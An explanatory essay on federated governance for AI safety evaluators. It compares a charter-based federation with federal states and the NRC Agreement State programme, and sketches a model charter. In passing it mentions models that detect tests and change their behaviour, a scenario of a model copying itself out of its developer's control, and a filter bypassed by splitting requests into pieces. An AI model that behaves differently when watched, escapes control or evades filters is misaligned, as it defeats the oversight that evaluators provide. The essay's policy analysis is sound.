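# Federated governance for safety organisations: semi-autonomous groups under a common charter

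## What a federated safety organisation is and how it differs from a federal state

A federated safety organisation is a set of separate groups that keep their own staff, boards and judgement but accept a common charter, which gives a central office limited powers over them. Suppose five groups test AI models for dangerous abilities. One knows about biological weapons, another about hacking, and each negotiates alone with the companies whose models it tests. The five then sign a charter that requires each group to insist on at least 20 working days for a test, publish its findings apart from narrow redactions, and open its files every few years to reviewers from the other four. A small central office keeps the standards up to date, arranges the reviews and can suspend a group that breaks the rules. It does not decide which models a group tests or what the group concludes.

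The nearest thing to a federated safety organisation in AI today is the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded and chairs the Forum, and describes it on its *Governance* page as a network of third-party evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Joe Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the Forum had twelve member organisations by November 2026. The Forum released a common standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. It includes a checklist on test conditions and conflicts of interest, which evaluators adopt voluntarily and fill in themselves.

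NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) shows how much force such a standard has. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. AEF-1 gives 20 business days as the minimum that an independent evaluation often needs. SecureBio cut the scope of its work, ended up with four days, and disclosed the shortfall, as an adopter of the standard should. Under the imagined charter, SecureBio would have had to turn the job down or answer to the central office for taking it.

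### Charter, members and central office

The charter is the written agreement that fixes what the groups must do, what they may decide alone, and what the central office may do to them. A member body is a group that has its own staff and board and has accepted the charter. The central office is whatever the charter sets up to write standards, check members or sanction them. It might be a secretariat of three people or a large inspectorate.

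The organisation is a federation if its central office has some powers of its own that members cannot individually refuse, and a confederation if the office acts only through the members and with their consent. Its name does not settle which it is. If three of the five groups can raise the 20-day rule to 30 days by vote and the other two must comply for as long as they stay, the five have a federation. If each group decides for itself whether the new figure applies to it, they have a confederation.

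Confederation and federation sit in the middle of a scale that runs from loose to tight control. The loosest arrangement is a network whose members exchange methods and findings but have no obligations to one another. In a slightly tighter one, members share a standard that each may adopt or ignore, which roughly describes the AI Evaluator Forum. Confederation comes next, then federation. The tightest is a single agency, whose local offices have no boards of their own and whose head can move their staff or close them down.

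The American political scientist William Riker described a similar scale for states in *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964). At one end, the central government can decide only a single narrow class of matters without asking the constituent governments; at the other, it can decide everything except one such class. The range is just as wide for safety bodies. A safety organisation can be a federation whether its central office can only suspend a member for falsifying a report or sets every test protocol.

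Proposals for international AI bodies do not settle where on this scale such a body should fall. The literature review *International AI Institutions*, which covers 49 such proposals, lists among its unanswered questions whether a new institution should be tightly centralised or should orchestrate the work of many others, and whether it should vote by consensus or simple majority. These questions overlap because a consensus rule gives each member a veto, and a body with vetoes drifts towards confederation even if its founders wanted a stronger central authority.

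### Overseers and operators

The members of a safety federation may be overseers or operators. Overseers inspect or test others, as ship classification societies do when they check vessels against technical rules. Operators run the hazardous plant themselves and review one another, as nuclear companies do through the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

Overseers depend on the firms they inspect for fees or access, so a member may go easy on a company to keep its business. Operators know the plant better than any outsider, but each reviewer works for a company that will itself be reviewed next year, and so has a reason to be lenient.

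Both kinds of member already exist in AI. Developers' own safety teams assess a model first. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report series from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, treats outside assessment as a way to confirm or supplement the firms' own claims. Governments also have institutes that assess models. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) notes that the federal body evaluating frontier models in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has counterparts in Canada, France and Singapore, and a loose network links such institutes.

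METR, probably the best known of the non-profit evaluators, describes its work as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

In AI, a federation of operators would join the developers, while a federation of overseers would join organisations such as METR and SecureBio. The government institutes fit awkwardly into either, since a minister is unlikely to let a private office suspend a public body.

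### The comparison with government

"Federal" comes from the Latin *foedus*, a covenant, and the political scientist Daniel Elazar based a theory on that meaning. *Exploring Federalism* (1987) sums up the federal principle as "self-rule plus shared rule": the parts govern themselves in some matters and together take part in governing the whole. Elazar called such a system non-centralised, because the parts hold their powers under the founding agreement and the centre has no right to take those powers away. In a decentralised system, a head office delegates powers and can take them back. Five testing groups under a charter that they wrote, and that only they can amend, are therefore non-centralised, while five regional branches of a national AI agency are only decentralised, however much freedom their directors have.

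Riker's definition is stricter and has three conditions. Two levels of government rule the same land and people, each level has at least one area in which it acts autonomously, and something guarantees that autonomy, even if only a statement in the constitution. A safety federation can meet the second and third conditions by contract, but not the first, because it rules no land or people. Most of the differences below follow from that.

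| | Federal state | Federation of private safety bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A constitution, binding on everyone in the territory | A contract, binding on those who sign |
| Line between members | Territory | Function or speciality; members may overlap |
| Coercive power | Police, fines, prison | Suspension, published criticism, contractual penalties |
| Money | Taxes | Dues, fees, grants |
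| Right to leave | Usually none, or only by negotiation | Resignation, perhaps after notice |
| Power to expel | Rarely exists | The normal last resort |
| Authority over individuals | Direct: the centre taxes and tries citizens | Mostly indirect, through the member that employs them |
| Disputes | A supreme or constitutional court | A panel or arbitrator named in the charter, with ordinary courts behind it |

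The rows on leaving and expulsion show an important difference. The US Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that a state cannot leave the Union by its own decision, and the Union has no procedure for expelling one, so they have to settle disputes within the system. Members of a safety federation can resign, and the federation can expel them. Expulsion is its strictest penalty, but it has the same effect as resigning, so it hurts a member only if membership is worth having.

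The word "federation" usually implies direct authority over individuals when applied to states, but not when applied to private bodies. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax their citizens, and the states often failed to pay. The constitution of 1787 let the new government tax people directly and try them in its own courts. Many political theorists treat this change as the line between confederation and federation. By that test, nearly every private safety federation is a confederation, because its central office deals with organisations rather than individuals. A looser test is whether a member can refuse a central decision. This suits private bodies better because they can grant a central office the power to bind members. A charter can also give the central office some direct authority over individuals.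 If the office licenses inspectors, one who falsifies a report loses the right to work for any member.

In a dispute between a federal government and a state, a constitutional court can rule against either. A charter that lets the central office judge its own disputes with members does not give them what Riker would call a guarantee of autonomy.

Riker also argued that federations begin as bargains under threat. Politicians who want more territory but cannot or will not conquer it offer terms, and those who accept give up some independence in exchange for protection or a share in the gains. The testing groups face no military threat, but they do face AI companies that "have all the bargaining power", as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR. A group that insists on 20 days for testing has to worry that another will accept four.

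### The Agreement States

The American Agreement State programme closely resembles a safety federation, but it has much that a private federation would have to do without. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that regulates civilian uses of radioactive material. According to *NRC & Agreement States*, by the agency's Andrea Kock, Congress added section 274 to the Atomic Energy Act in 1959. The section allows the NRC to hand part of its authority to a state. The NRC's *Agreement State Program* page lists the materials a state can take over regulating: radioisotopes, uranium and thorium, and certain quantities of "special nuclear materials", the class that includes plutonium and enriched uranium. In practice, these are the radioactive sources in hospitals, factories and university laboratories.

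The NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States* describes how a state becomes an Agreement State. The governor sends a letter of intent, and the state then submits its legislation, regulations, procedures, details of its qualified staff and a draft agreement. NRC staff judge whether the programme is adequate to protect public health and safety and whether it is compatible with the NRC's own. The agency advertises the proposal for four consecutive weeks and answers every public comment. Once the governor and the NRC's chairman sign the agreement, the licences move to the state. The Commission then, in the words of the NRC's *Connecticut Agreement Application Process*, "discontinues regulatory authority" over the material in question, and it does not keep a parallel set of inspectors for the same hospitals.

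Even in Agreement States, the NRC keeps authority over what is most dangerous, including all commercial reactors, research reactors and fuel cycle facilities. Indiana's governor requested an agreement in January 2026. PolicyRisk's *Indiana Grabs Nuclear Safety Reins from Feds* reports that the proposed text also reserves uranium enrichment, imports and exports, and disposal at sea for the NRC.

Within those limits, the states do most of the regulating. According to the NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026), 40 states controlled 14,916 of the country's 16,740 licences, or 89 per cent, in March 2026. A state can take over just a small part of the licensing within its borders. Wyoming held only 14 licences, none of them industrial, medical or academic, while the NRC held 70 there. Wyoming signed an amended agreement the next month, according to the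 NRC's *Agreement State Communications for 2026* (2026).

After a state joins, teams of NRC and state staff review its programme every four years on average. They look at staffing and training, the status and quality of inspections, the technical quality of licensing, and the response to incidents and allegations. The same kind of team reviews the NRC's own materials programme by the same criteria, so state officials also examine the federal regulator. State rules must follow the NRC's standards, though particular requirements may differ somewhat. States also help develop the standards, and a list of joint working groups published by the NRC (2026) cites a policy of giving them "early and substantive involvement" in new rules and guidance. This arrangement fits Elazar's formula well, because the states rule themselves on licences and share in ruling the whole.

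However, Section 274 also allows the Commission to suspend or end an agreement and take back its authority if it finds that public safety requires this or that the state has not met the section's terms. In Elazar's vocabulary, this makes the programme a case of decentralisation inside a federal state. It also means that a state gains little by threatening to leave. If Texas gave up its agreement, the NRC would take over its 1,323 licences, and federal inspectors would replace state ones. The NRC already regulates all 338 licences in Michigan, which has no agreement.

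### When the members can resign

Unlike the states, the five testing groups have no such floor. A group that resigns keeps its staff, methods and contracts, and goes on testing the same models without being bound by the charter. No central office takes over its work. The companies whose models it tests lose nothing, and may prefer the change if the charter was strict.

The members also have much less power over the companies than a state has over a hospital. A state agency can refuse a licence, inspect and enforce, while a testing group has access because the company allows it. Even an obedient member could meet the 20-day rule only by persuading the company or turning down the job.

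The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can find a state programme inadequate without worrying that the state will set up a rival. When the central office of a private federation tightens a rule, it has to consider which members will leave, and the members most likely to leave are those the rule was meant to correct. The office may therefore end up writing standards that its weakest member already meets.

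Outside parties can make it harder for a group to leave a federation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. If they agreed to accept only evaluators in good standing with a federation, or if a law or an insurer imposed the same condition, a group that resigned would lose its clients. Expulsion would then be almost as serious as losing a licence. But the federation would have this power only for as long as whoever imposed the condition kept it in place.

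Easy exit also protects members if people friendly to the companies take over the central office. Members could leave and say why, and the office would be left with a charter but no members. Citizens of a federal state have no such remedy against a captured national regulator. A charter's drafters have to make leaving hard enough to hold a member that dislikes a finding, but easy enough to release one that has good reason to distrust the centre.

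### Independence

Two criteria are useful for comparing a federation with its alternatives. The first is independence, which depends on who appoints the overseer, pays it, grants it access, controls what it publishes, and can dismiss it. An overseer can be more independent in some of these respects than in others, so a reader learns little from a general claim that it is independent.

METR depends on AI companies for access but not for income. It runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But the companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October 2026 six METR employees have had company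 hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic. That is far more than most evaluators get, and Anthropic decides whether it continues.

Control over publication varies even within one company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier do not. METR, alone in the top tier, can publish without approval, subject to redactions in narrow categories, and can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Even so, NDTV reports that in a separate METR assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, the company's redactions limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates of how fast AI development was accelerating.

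Existing rules for evaluators cover some of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further, asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the company, keep full editorial control, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a contract to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, which on any natural reading breaks the letter's condition on other significant business.

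Bak-Coleman (2026) goes through AEF-1's own gaps clause by clause in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so a person who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. METR disclosed that one evaluator on an assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly rule out control of the evaluator by a rival of the company under test, though it does rule out control by the company itself.

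Better drafting could close those gaps, but it would not resolve Bak-Coleman's broader complaint. Many of the Forum's members draw on the same circle of donors, some of whom have invested in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman bases the argument on this structure and on public trust, and does not identify a finding that a donor changed. Shared funding is still a serious problem, particularly for a federation, because twelve members with the same backers are less independent than their separate boards suggest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund. That would loosen the tie between an evaluator and any single company, though the money would still come from the industry.

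Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Bak-Coleman cites a workable compromise that American heart specialists use for their clinical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

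### Effectiveness

The second yardstick, effectiveness, means accidents and errors prevented. Regulators tend to report inspections instead, which are far easier to count. The NRC reviews state programmes carefully, but the indicators in its backgrounder concern staffing, inspections, licensing and the handling of incidents. These are signs of a competent regulator, but they don't measure how many patients it saved from an overdose.

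In AI the gap between activity and result is wider. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to infer much from test results about behaviour outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An evaluator could complete every planned test and publish on time without preventing any harm. Independence does not solve this, since SecureBio would have had four days with Astra regardless of who paid its staff.

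Prevented accidents leave no record, so evidence of prevention has to be indirect. Researchers can compare the accident rates of members and non-members, or of the same firms before and after an overseer gained its powers. They can also plant known faults and count how many the inspectors find. Each method can mislead. Careful firms may be the first to join, which makes membership look protective even if it isn't. Reported accidents often rise when counting improves. Tests with planted faults cover only the kinds of fault that the researchers thought of.

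## The case for a federation, and what its charter would say

Supporters of a federation start from the fact that nobody can yet show which ways of testing an AI model prevent harm. A single body might pick the wrong method and apply it everywhere, while five groups can try several methods on the same model and compare results. If one group's written questions miss a danger that another group finds by giving the model real tools, the first group can change its test the next month without persuading a head office.

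Separate groups also know different things. A team that has studied biological weapons for years knows which laboratory steps amateurs usually fail at, and a team in Nairobi will notice failures in Swahili that a team in San Francisco would not think to look for. Evaluators already combine their specialities. In RAND's *Canary* project, the research institute contributes its experience in policy research, and METR contributes its skill in testing how models act on their own.

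Supporters also argue that a federation is harder to capture, meaning harder to turn towards serving the interests of those it oversees. A company would have to win over several boards instead of one agency's leadership, and any board that held out could still publish. A federation may also survive the loss of a member. The US government used to run a consortium of outside organisations under its AI Safety Institute. NIST, the federal standards agency in charge of it, has since dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and turned it towards AI innovation and adoption. If all American work on dangerous capabilities had depended on that consortium, this one decision could have redirected all of it.

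This only helps if the members don't all fail together. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail. Plausible causes include politics and the donors that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum share. The network of government institutes, founded in November 2024, changed course despite having ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, again without the word "safety", and its guidance for evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026) describes a new focus on the science of evaluation.

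### Many centres under shared rules

The theory behind the case for a federation comes from a dispute about American suburbs. Reformers in the 1950s saw chaos in metropolitan areas with dozens of overlapping towns, school boards and water districts, and wanted to merge these bodies. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren responded in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They called such an area "polycentric", meaning that it had many centres of decision that were formally independent of one another. They argued that these centres could still work as a system if they competed, made contracts and took their conflicts to a common forum.

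Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for work on how communities manage shared resources, tested the idea on police forces. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), reports that studies in several American cities found no large, centralised department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods. A comparison of 80 metropolitan areas found that policing was more efficient where many separate forces did the direct work, such as patrols, while only a few bodies supplied radio communications and crime laboratories.

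That refinement suggests that a charter should leave members the work that depends on knowing the particular case, and give a central office only the jobs that members do badly or wastefully on their own. But AI companies, unlike burglars with the police, largely choose who tests them, so in a field with many evaluators, the evaluators may end up competing to be easy to deal with.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies Elinor Ostrom's idea to emergencies. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how companies, cloud providers and regulators would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha thinks a global agreement with binding enforcement is unrealistic while states distrust one another, and that coordination should therefore begin on a smaller scale, such as within one country, between two allies or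 among a group of labs, and spread as trust grows. The participants' procedures must be compatible but can differ.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel with rotating members writes scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Each company, cloud provider, infrastructure operator and agency then files a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it has committed. A public authority compares the plans to find gaps. A company with a good plan might get easier access to public computing or government contracts, and one that failed to act on its own trigger might forfeit a bond. The argument rests partly on climate cooperation experiments, in which players who all wanted to avoid a catastrophe contributed too little once they no longer knew where the threshold lay. Mengesha infers that safety bodies,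 too, will hold back unless they can see what the others intend. The registry falls short of a federation because each participant writes its own plan and the authority only suggests improvements.

In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, called for a "federated network" of AI safety, security and trust institutes, some governmental and others independent or based in universities. The institutes would report incidents in a common format, share test methods and data, and keep an up-to-date list of who can do what. Regional networks would contribute knowledge of local languages and conditions, and would help shape the international baselines, which a handful of countries now set.

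The model for this is the internet, which works through common standards without a single authority. The analogy is limited because a computer that ignores the internet's protocols cannot connect, while an evaluator that ignores a reporting standard can still publish a report, which the company under test may prefer. The Atlantic Council's proposal uses the word "federated", but it describes a network because it includes no body with the power to object.

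### The consortium proposed in 2023

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, designed a body with far more power. At the time they could list only six outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks, and they thought that only one, RAND, had a strong record of objective research. The others had close ties to the companies. They also feared forum shopping, in which a company picks the inspector it expects to be most lenient. If a law required an approved evaluation before release, developers would do this because every approval would be worth the same to them.

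The consortium would stand between developers, evaluators and governments. Its work on a new model would go roughly like this:

1. The developer applies to the consortium before training begins.
2. The consortium classifies the planned system, mainly by the computing power that its training will use. A system that pushes the limits of current capabilities is "frontier", and one comparable to the previous generation is "fringe".
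3. Evaluators with the highest accreditation test a frontier system repeatedly during training and try to provoke dangerous behaviour that no existing test covers. A fringe system goes through equally strict tests, but these have already proved themselves on the previous generation.
4. Each evaluator writes a report and recommends approval or rejection.
5. If an evaluator finds an unexpected dangerous capability, the consortium passes the news to other evaluators and developers, much as security researchers share a newly found software flaw. It coordinates a response, which might be a pause by several companies, and revises the standards.

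Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer two ways of matching evaluators to systems. The consortium could assign each part of the work to the organisation that is best at it, or it could accredit evaluators for particular risks, such as biological or cyber risks, and leave the rest to a market. Expert panels without conflicts of interest would award a small, fixed number of certificates for each risk, so that evaluators competed on research quality rather than leniency. Under this cap, though, a good newcomer might have to wait for an established evaluator to lose its certificate.

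The rules on independence are brief. Evaluators would make their own decisions about approvals, priorities and spending. The consortium would fix the price of each kind of frontier evaluation, which would let it pay more for work on neglected risks. It might also hide evaluators' identities from developers so that they would not lose future work for writing a harsh report, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that this could work in a close-knit field. The rules barely mention shareholdings and job moves, which AEF-1 later tried to cover.

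The board is the vaguest part of the design. The closing plan lists an advisory board, a board of directors and an executive team, but does not specify their size or powers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want the governing body to mix policymakers, academics and experts on AI, risk and the capabilities under test, because a consortium dominated by developers or evaluators could become a lobby. Members with a conflict of interest might be allowed to join but not to take part in decisions. The consortium might borrow from the decision-making at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the funders decide budgets and broad aims while researchers largely control daily operations. The proposal does not recommend any single structure.

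A workshop version, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. The full proposal ended with a six-step plan, from collecting feedback to forming the consortium, which nobody appears to have completed. Other bodies have since taken up parts of the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum writes standards for evaluators, and two of the 2023 authors, José Hernández-Orallo and Kevin Frazier, signed its open letter. The governments' network has issued guidance for third-party evaluators, and the Frontier Model Forum brings developers together. None of the three has the powers that would have made the consortium a federation, which were to accredit evaluators and decide who tests which model.

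### A model charter

The charter below is a reconstruction based on these proposals, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard and open letter, and existing bodies such as the Agreement State programme. No organisation has adopted it, and its time limits and voting thresholds are illustrative. It describes a federation of overseers, which signs contracts with the developers whose models its members test.

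| Article | Central office | Member body |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Admission | Admits applicants by published criteria | Chooses its own staff, board and speciality |
| 2. Minimum standards | Sets the conditions that every test must meet | Chooses its methods and may exceed the minimum |
| 3. Access to models | Negotiates one set of terms with each developer | Decides how to use the access |
| 4. Pooled funding | Collects the money and pays it out by formula | Controls its own budget |
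| 5. Assignment of reviewers | Draws reviewers by lot from qualified members | Picks its team and may decline for stated reasons |
| 6. Review of members | Schedules reviews and publishes the results | Supplies reviewers and answers findings |
| 7. Publication and dissent | Hosts all reports and runs a short security check | Publishes its conclusions without approval |
| 8. Sanctions | Brings cases before an independent panel | Disciplines its own staff and may appeal |
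| 9. Emergencies | Alerts others and orders urgent retests | May raise the alarm on its own |
| 10. Amendment and exit | Organises votes but has none | Votes on amendments and may resign |

Existing members have reasons to keep out a rival or an awkward critic, so Article 1 does not let them vote on applicants. Instead, the office judges applicants on competence, security, ownership, income and recent employment. It could borrow some of its criteria from the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report on the same problem. The office has no say in whom a member hires, because choosing members' staff would soon turn them into branches of the office. Developers can join as non-voting members, as in the 2023 proposal.

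Article 2 sets common conditions for tests but lets members choose their own methods. The conditions include the 20 working days, the disclosure of conflicts and a common report format. If each member set its own conditions, a company could bargain them down. Clear minimums would also help companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that do not know which standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. If the office prescribed the methods, every member would miss the same dangers, and developers could train their models to pass one known set of tests.

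Conditions and methods will sometimes be hard to tell apart. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects and joint tests by several countries, found that AEF-1 fitted some of the study's cases imperfectly, because AEF-1's drafters had outside tests of developers' systems in mind. According to AISI, the governments' network has left open how flexible a common report template should be.

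### Access, money and assignments

An evaluator may soften a report hoping the company will invite it back, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. Under Article 3 of the charter, a company has to offer every member the same terms, so the company cannot reward friendly members with better ones. A starting point for those terms is in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter: access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff, and a direct line to the board.

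Staff who talk to evaluators need protection too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. The access contract could specify in advance which staff may talk to evaluators and what they may share.

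The office negotiates access to developers' models, but testing should not run through its computers. If all of it did, one break-in could expose every developer's models, and one quarrel could shut out every member. Joint bargaining also carries a legal risk, because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw the same risk in fixed prices for evaluations.

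Article 4 adopts the AI Assessment Fund that Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading developer would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent. A company that spent $19 billion would owe about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million, which is in the range of what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would administer the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. It earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

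If the office running a pooled fund decided each grant separately, it could withhold money from a member it disliked. The charter therefore sets a funding formula for several years at a time and lets members raise other money within disclosed limits. Contributions buy no votes, much as at CERN, where member states pay according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that larger contributors to CERN have occasionally sought more influence and have mostly failed.

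Article 5 assigns reviewers by lottery among members that have the right expertise and no conflicts, much as researchers randomly assigned factory auditors in an experiment in Gujarat. Letting developers pick their own reviewers would bring back forum shopping, and an office free to choose could send the most lenient reviewer to a company it favoured. The lottery loses some of the careful matching in the 2023 proposal but is harder to rig. In a field of a few dozen organisations, though, only two or three members may be eligible for a draw that requires a rare speciality.

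Article 5 counts ties to a competitor as a conflict of interest. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that if Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require only that Goodfire disclose it. The charter would instead exclude Goodfire from the draw for OpenAI's models.

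### Keeping members honest

Article 6 follows the Agreement State pattern of peer review. About every four years, a team drawn largely from other members reopens a sample of a member's old cases and checks whether the files support the reports. The team might also give the member a model with a known fault to see whether the member finds it. Members that arranged their own reviews could agree to be lenient with one another. Central staff working alone would know less about the work, and the central office could time a review to punish a critic. The team also reviews the central office, just as state officials help to review the NRC.

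The right to publish is the members' most important protection in the charter. If the office had to approve reports, anyone who captured it could silence every member, and the founders wanted to avoid such a single point of capture. Yet some details must stay secret, and one careless member could publish dangerous instructions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, recommends openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods but would withhold sensitive biological or cyber data and ways of defeating safeguards. Article 7 gives a security panel ten working days to remove such details but does not let it alter conclusions. Where members disagree, the office publishes their reports side by side.

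Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) found that long-lasting arrangements for sharing pastures, fisheries and irrigation water tended to punish a first offence lightly and repeated ones more heavily. The sanctions in Article 8 follow this pattern, starting with a private warning and moving on to a published finding, loss of new assignments, suspension and finally expulsion. A panel that neither the members nor the office can dismiss decides each case, because members would be tempted to protect their friends and the office cannot fairly judge its own accusations.

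Article 9 deals with emergencies, when groups acting alone may send governments contradictory warnings or each wait for another to speak first. The office can alert members, developers and governments and order an urgent retest, but these powers lapse after 14 days unless the members renew them. Developers and members file response plans in advance, as Mengesha suggests. Any member can still contact a government directly, in case the office ignores a warning. The charter does not give the office the power to stop a release. That power would have to come from a government or a contract the developer had signed.

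Under Article 10, two-thirds of the members can amend the charter, but removing the right to publish requires all of them. The founders might have to agree on the first standards by consensus, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect, but later ordinary changes do not require consensus, so no single member can block them. If the office could amend the charter alone, the members would keep their powers only as long as it allowed. A member can resign on a year's notice once it has finished its assigned work, or immediately if the panel finds that the office has broken the charter. The office cannot refuse a resignation, because members must be able to leave if the office is captured.

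### A disputed finding

Suppose a developer submits a new model, and the lottery picks two members, Alder and Birch, to test it. Both test whether the model helps untrained people complete a difficult laboratory step, using harmless materials. At Alder, 9 of 20 volunteers succeed with the model and 3 of 20 with only a search engine, so Alder reports a dangerous capability. The developer objects that Alder tested the model without the filter customers would get. At Birch, 5 of 20 succeed with the model and 4 of 20 without it, so Birch sees little cause for alarm.

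Alder tells the developer and the office on the same day. Under Article 9, the office alerts the other members and a government contact, then looks up the response plan that the developer filed. In that plan, the developer promised to hold back the model after any credible report of this kind until a retest cleared it or the developer had removed the danger. The office draws a third member, Cedar, for an urgent retest and does not itself rule on who is right. The access contract requires the developer to supply the model both with and without its filter, and the pooled fund pays for the retest, so the developer cannot limit the work by withholding a fee.

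Cedar first compares the other two groups' trials. Across both, 14 of 40 people succeeded with the model and 7 of 40 without it, and with so few volunteers, chance could explain much of the difference between Alder's and Birch's results. But Alder also gave its volunteers two days, while Birch gave them two hours. Cedar runs a larger trial with both time limits and finds that the model helps people who have two days. It also finds that the filter blocks direct requests but lets the same requests through when they are split into small pieces. The developer was right to want the filter tested, but the filter doesn't remove the danger that Alder found.

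The security panel removes the prompts and the name of the laboratory step, and the office publishes all three reports with the developer's reply. Birch may stand by its conclusion and faces no penalty for an honest disagreement, but it would face a penalty if a later peer review found that it had shortened its sessions to please the developer.

If the developer now releases the model with the filter unchanged, the office can announce that the company broke its own plan. Any stronger response depends on the contract or on a government. The dispute has also taken perhaps six weeks, which is a long time in an industry where SecureBio had four days to test Astra.

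### Whether members would sign

The groups with the best access have the most to lose from such a charter. METR has better access to Anthropic than any other evaluator. As a member, it would have to accept common terms of access and let a lottery decide whose models it tested. A group with poor access would gain from both changes. The groups a federation most needs therefore have the least reason to join, and they can make their membership conditional on leaving out the binding articles. Without those articles, the federation would really be a confederation, or just a network. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that their consortium could fail in a similar way, by writing standards it could not enforce. They also warn that companies might join to bend the rules in their own favour, or to learn from others while contributing nothing.

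Supporters reply that a weak arrangement now is better than a strong one that arrives too late. Mengesha concedes that no mechanism can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but argues that institutions need practice and should start now. Mengesha cites the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. Countries' capacity to carry out those rules still lags behind their formal commitments, which Mengesha takes as a reason to start early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would accept starting with a few willing evaluators and at least one willing developer, or with common standards alone. In return for the power they gave up, members would get benefits such as steadier funding and some protection from an angry client.

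This is a good argument for starting, but it doesn't show that a loose body will later gain more power over its members. Each new power would need the consent of members that may have joined because the body was loose. A pooled fund could give them a reason to consent by paying only those that accept the binding articles. But most of the money would have to come from developers, and a developer that expects a harsh review has little reason to contribute unless it is forced to.

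## The case for cooperation without a binding charter

Supporters of looser cooperation want safety groups to exchange methods and findings, lend one another staff and publish joint advice, without giving up any power or making binding commitments. An institute that disagrees with the advice can ignore it and stay in the group, so it has little to lose by joining.

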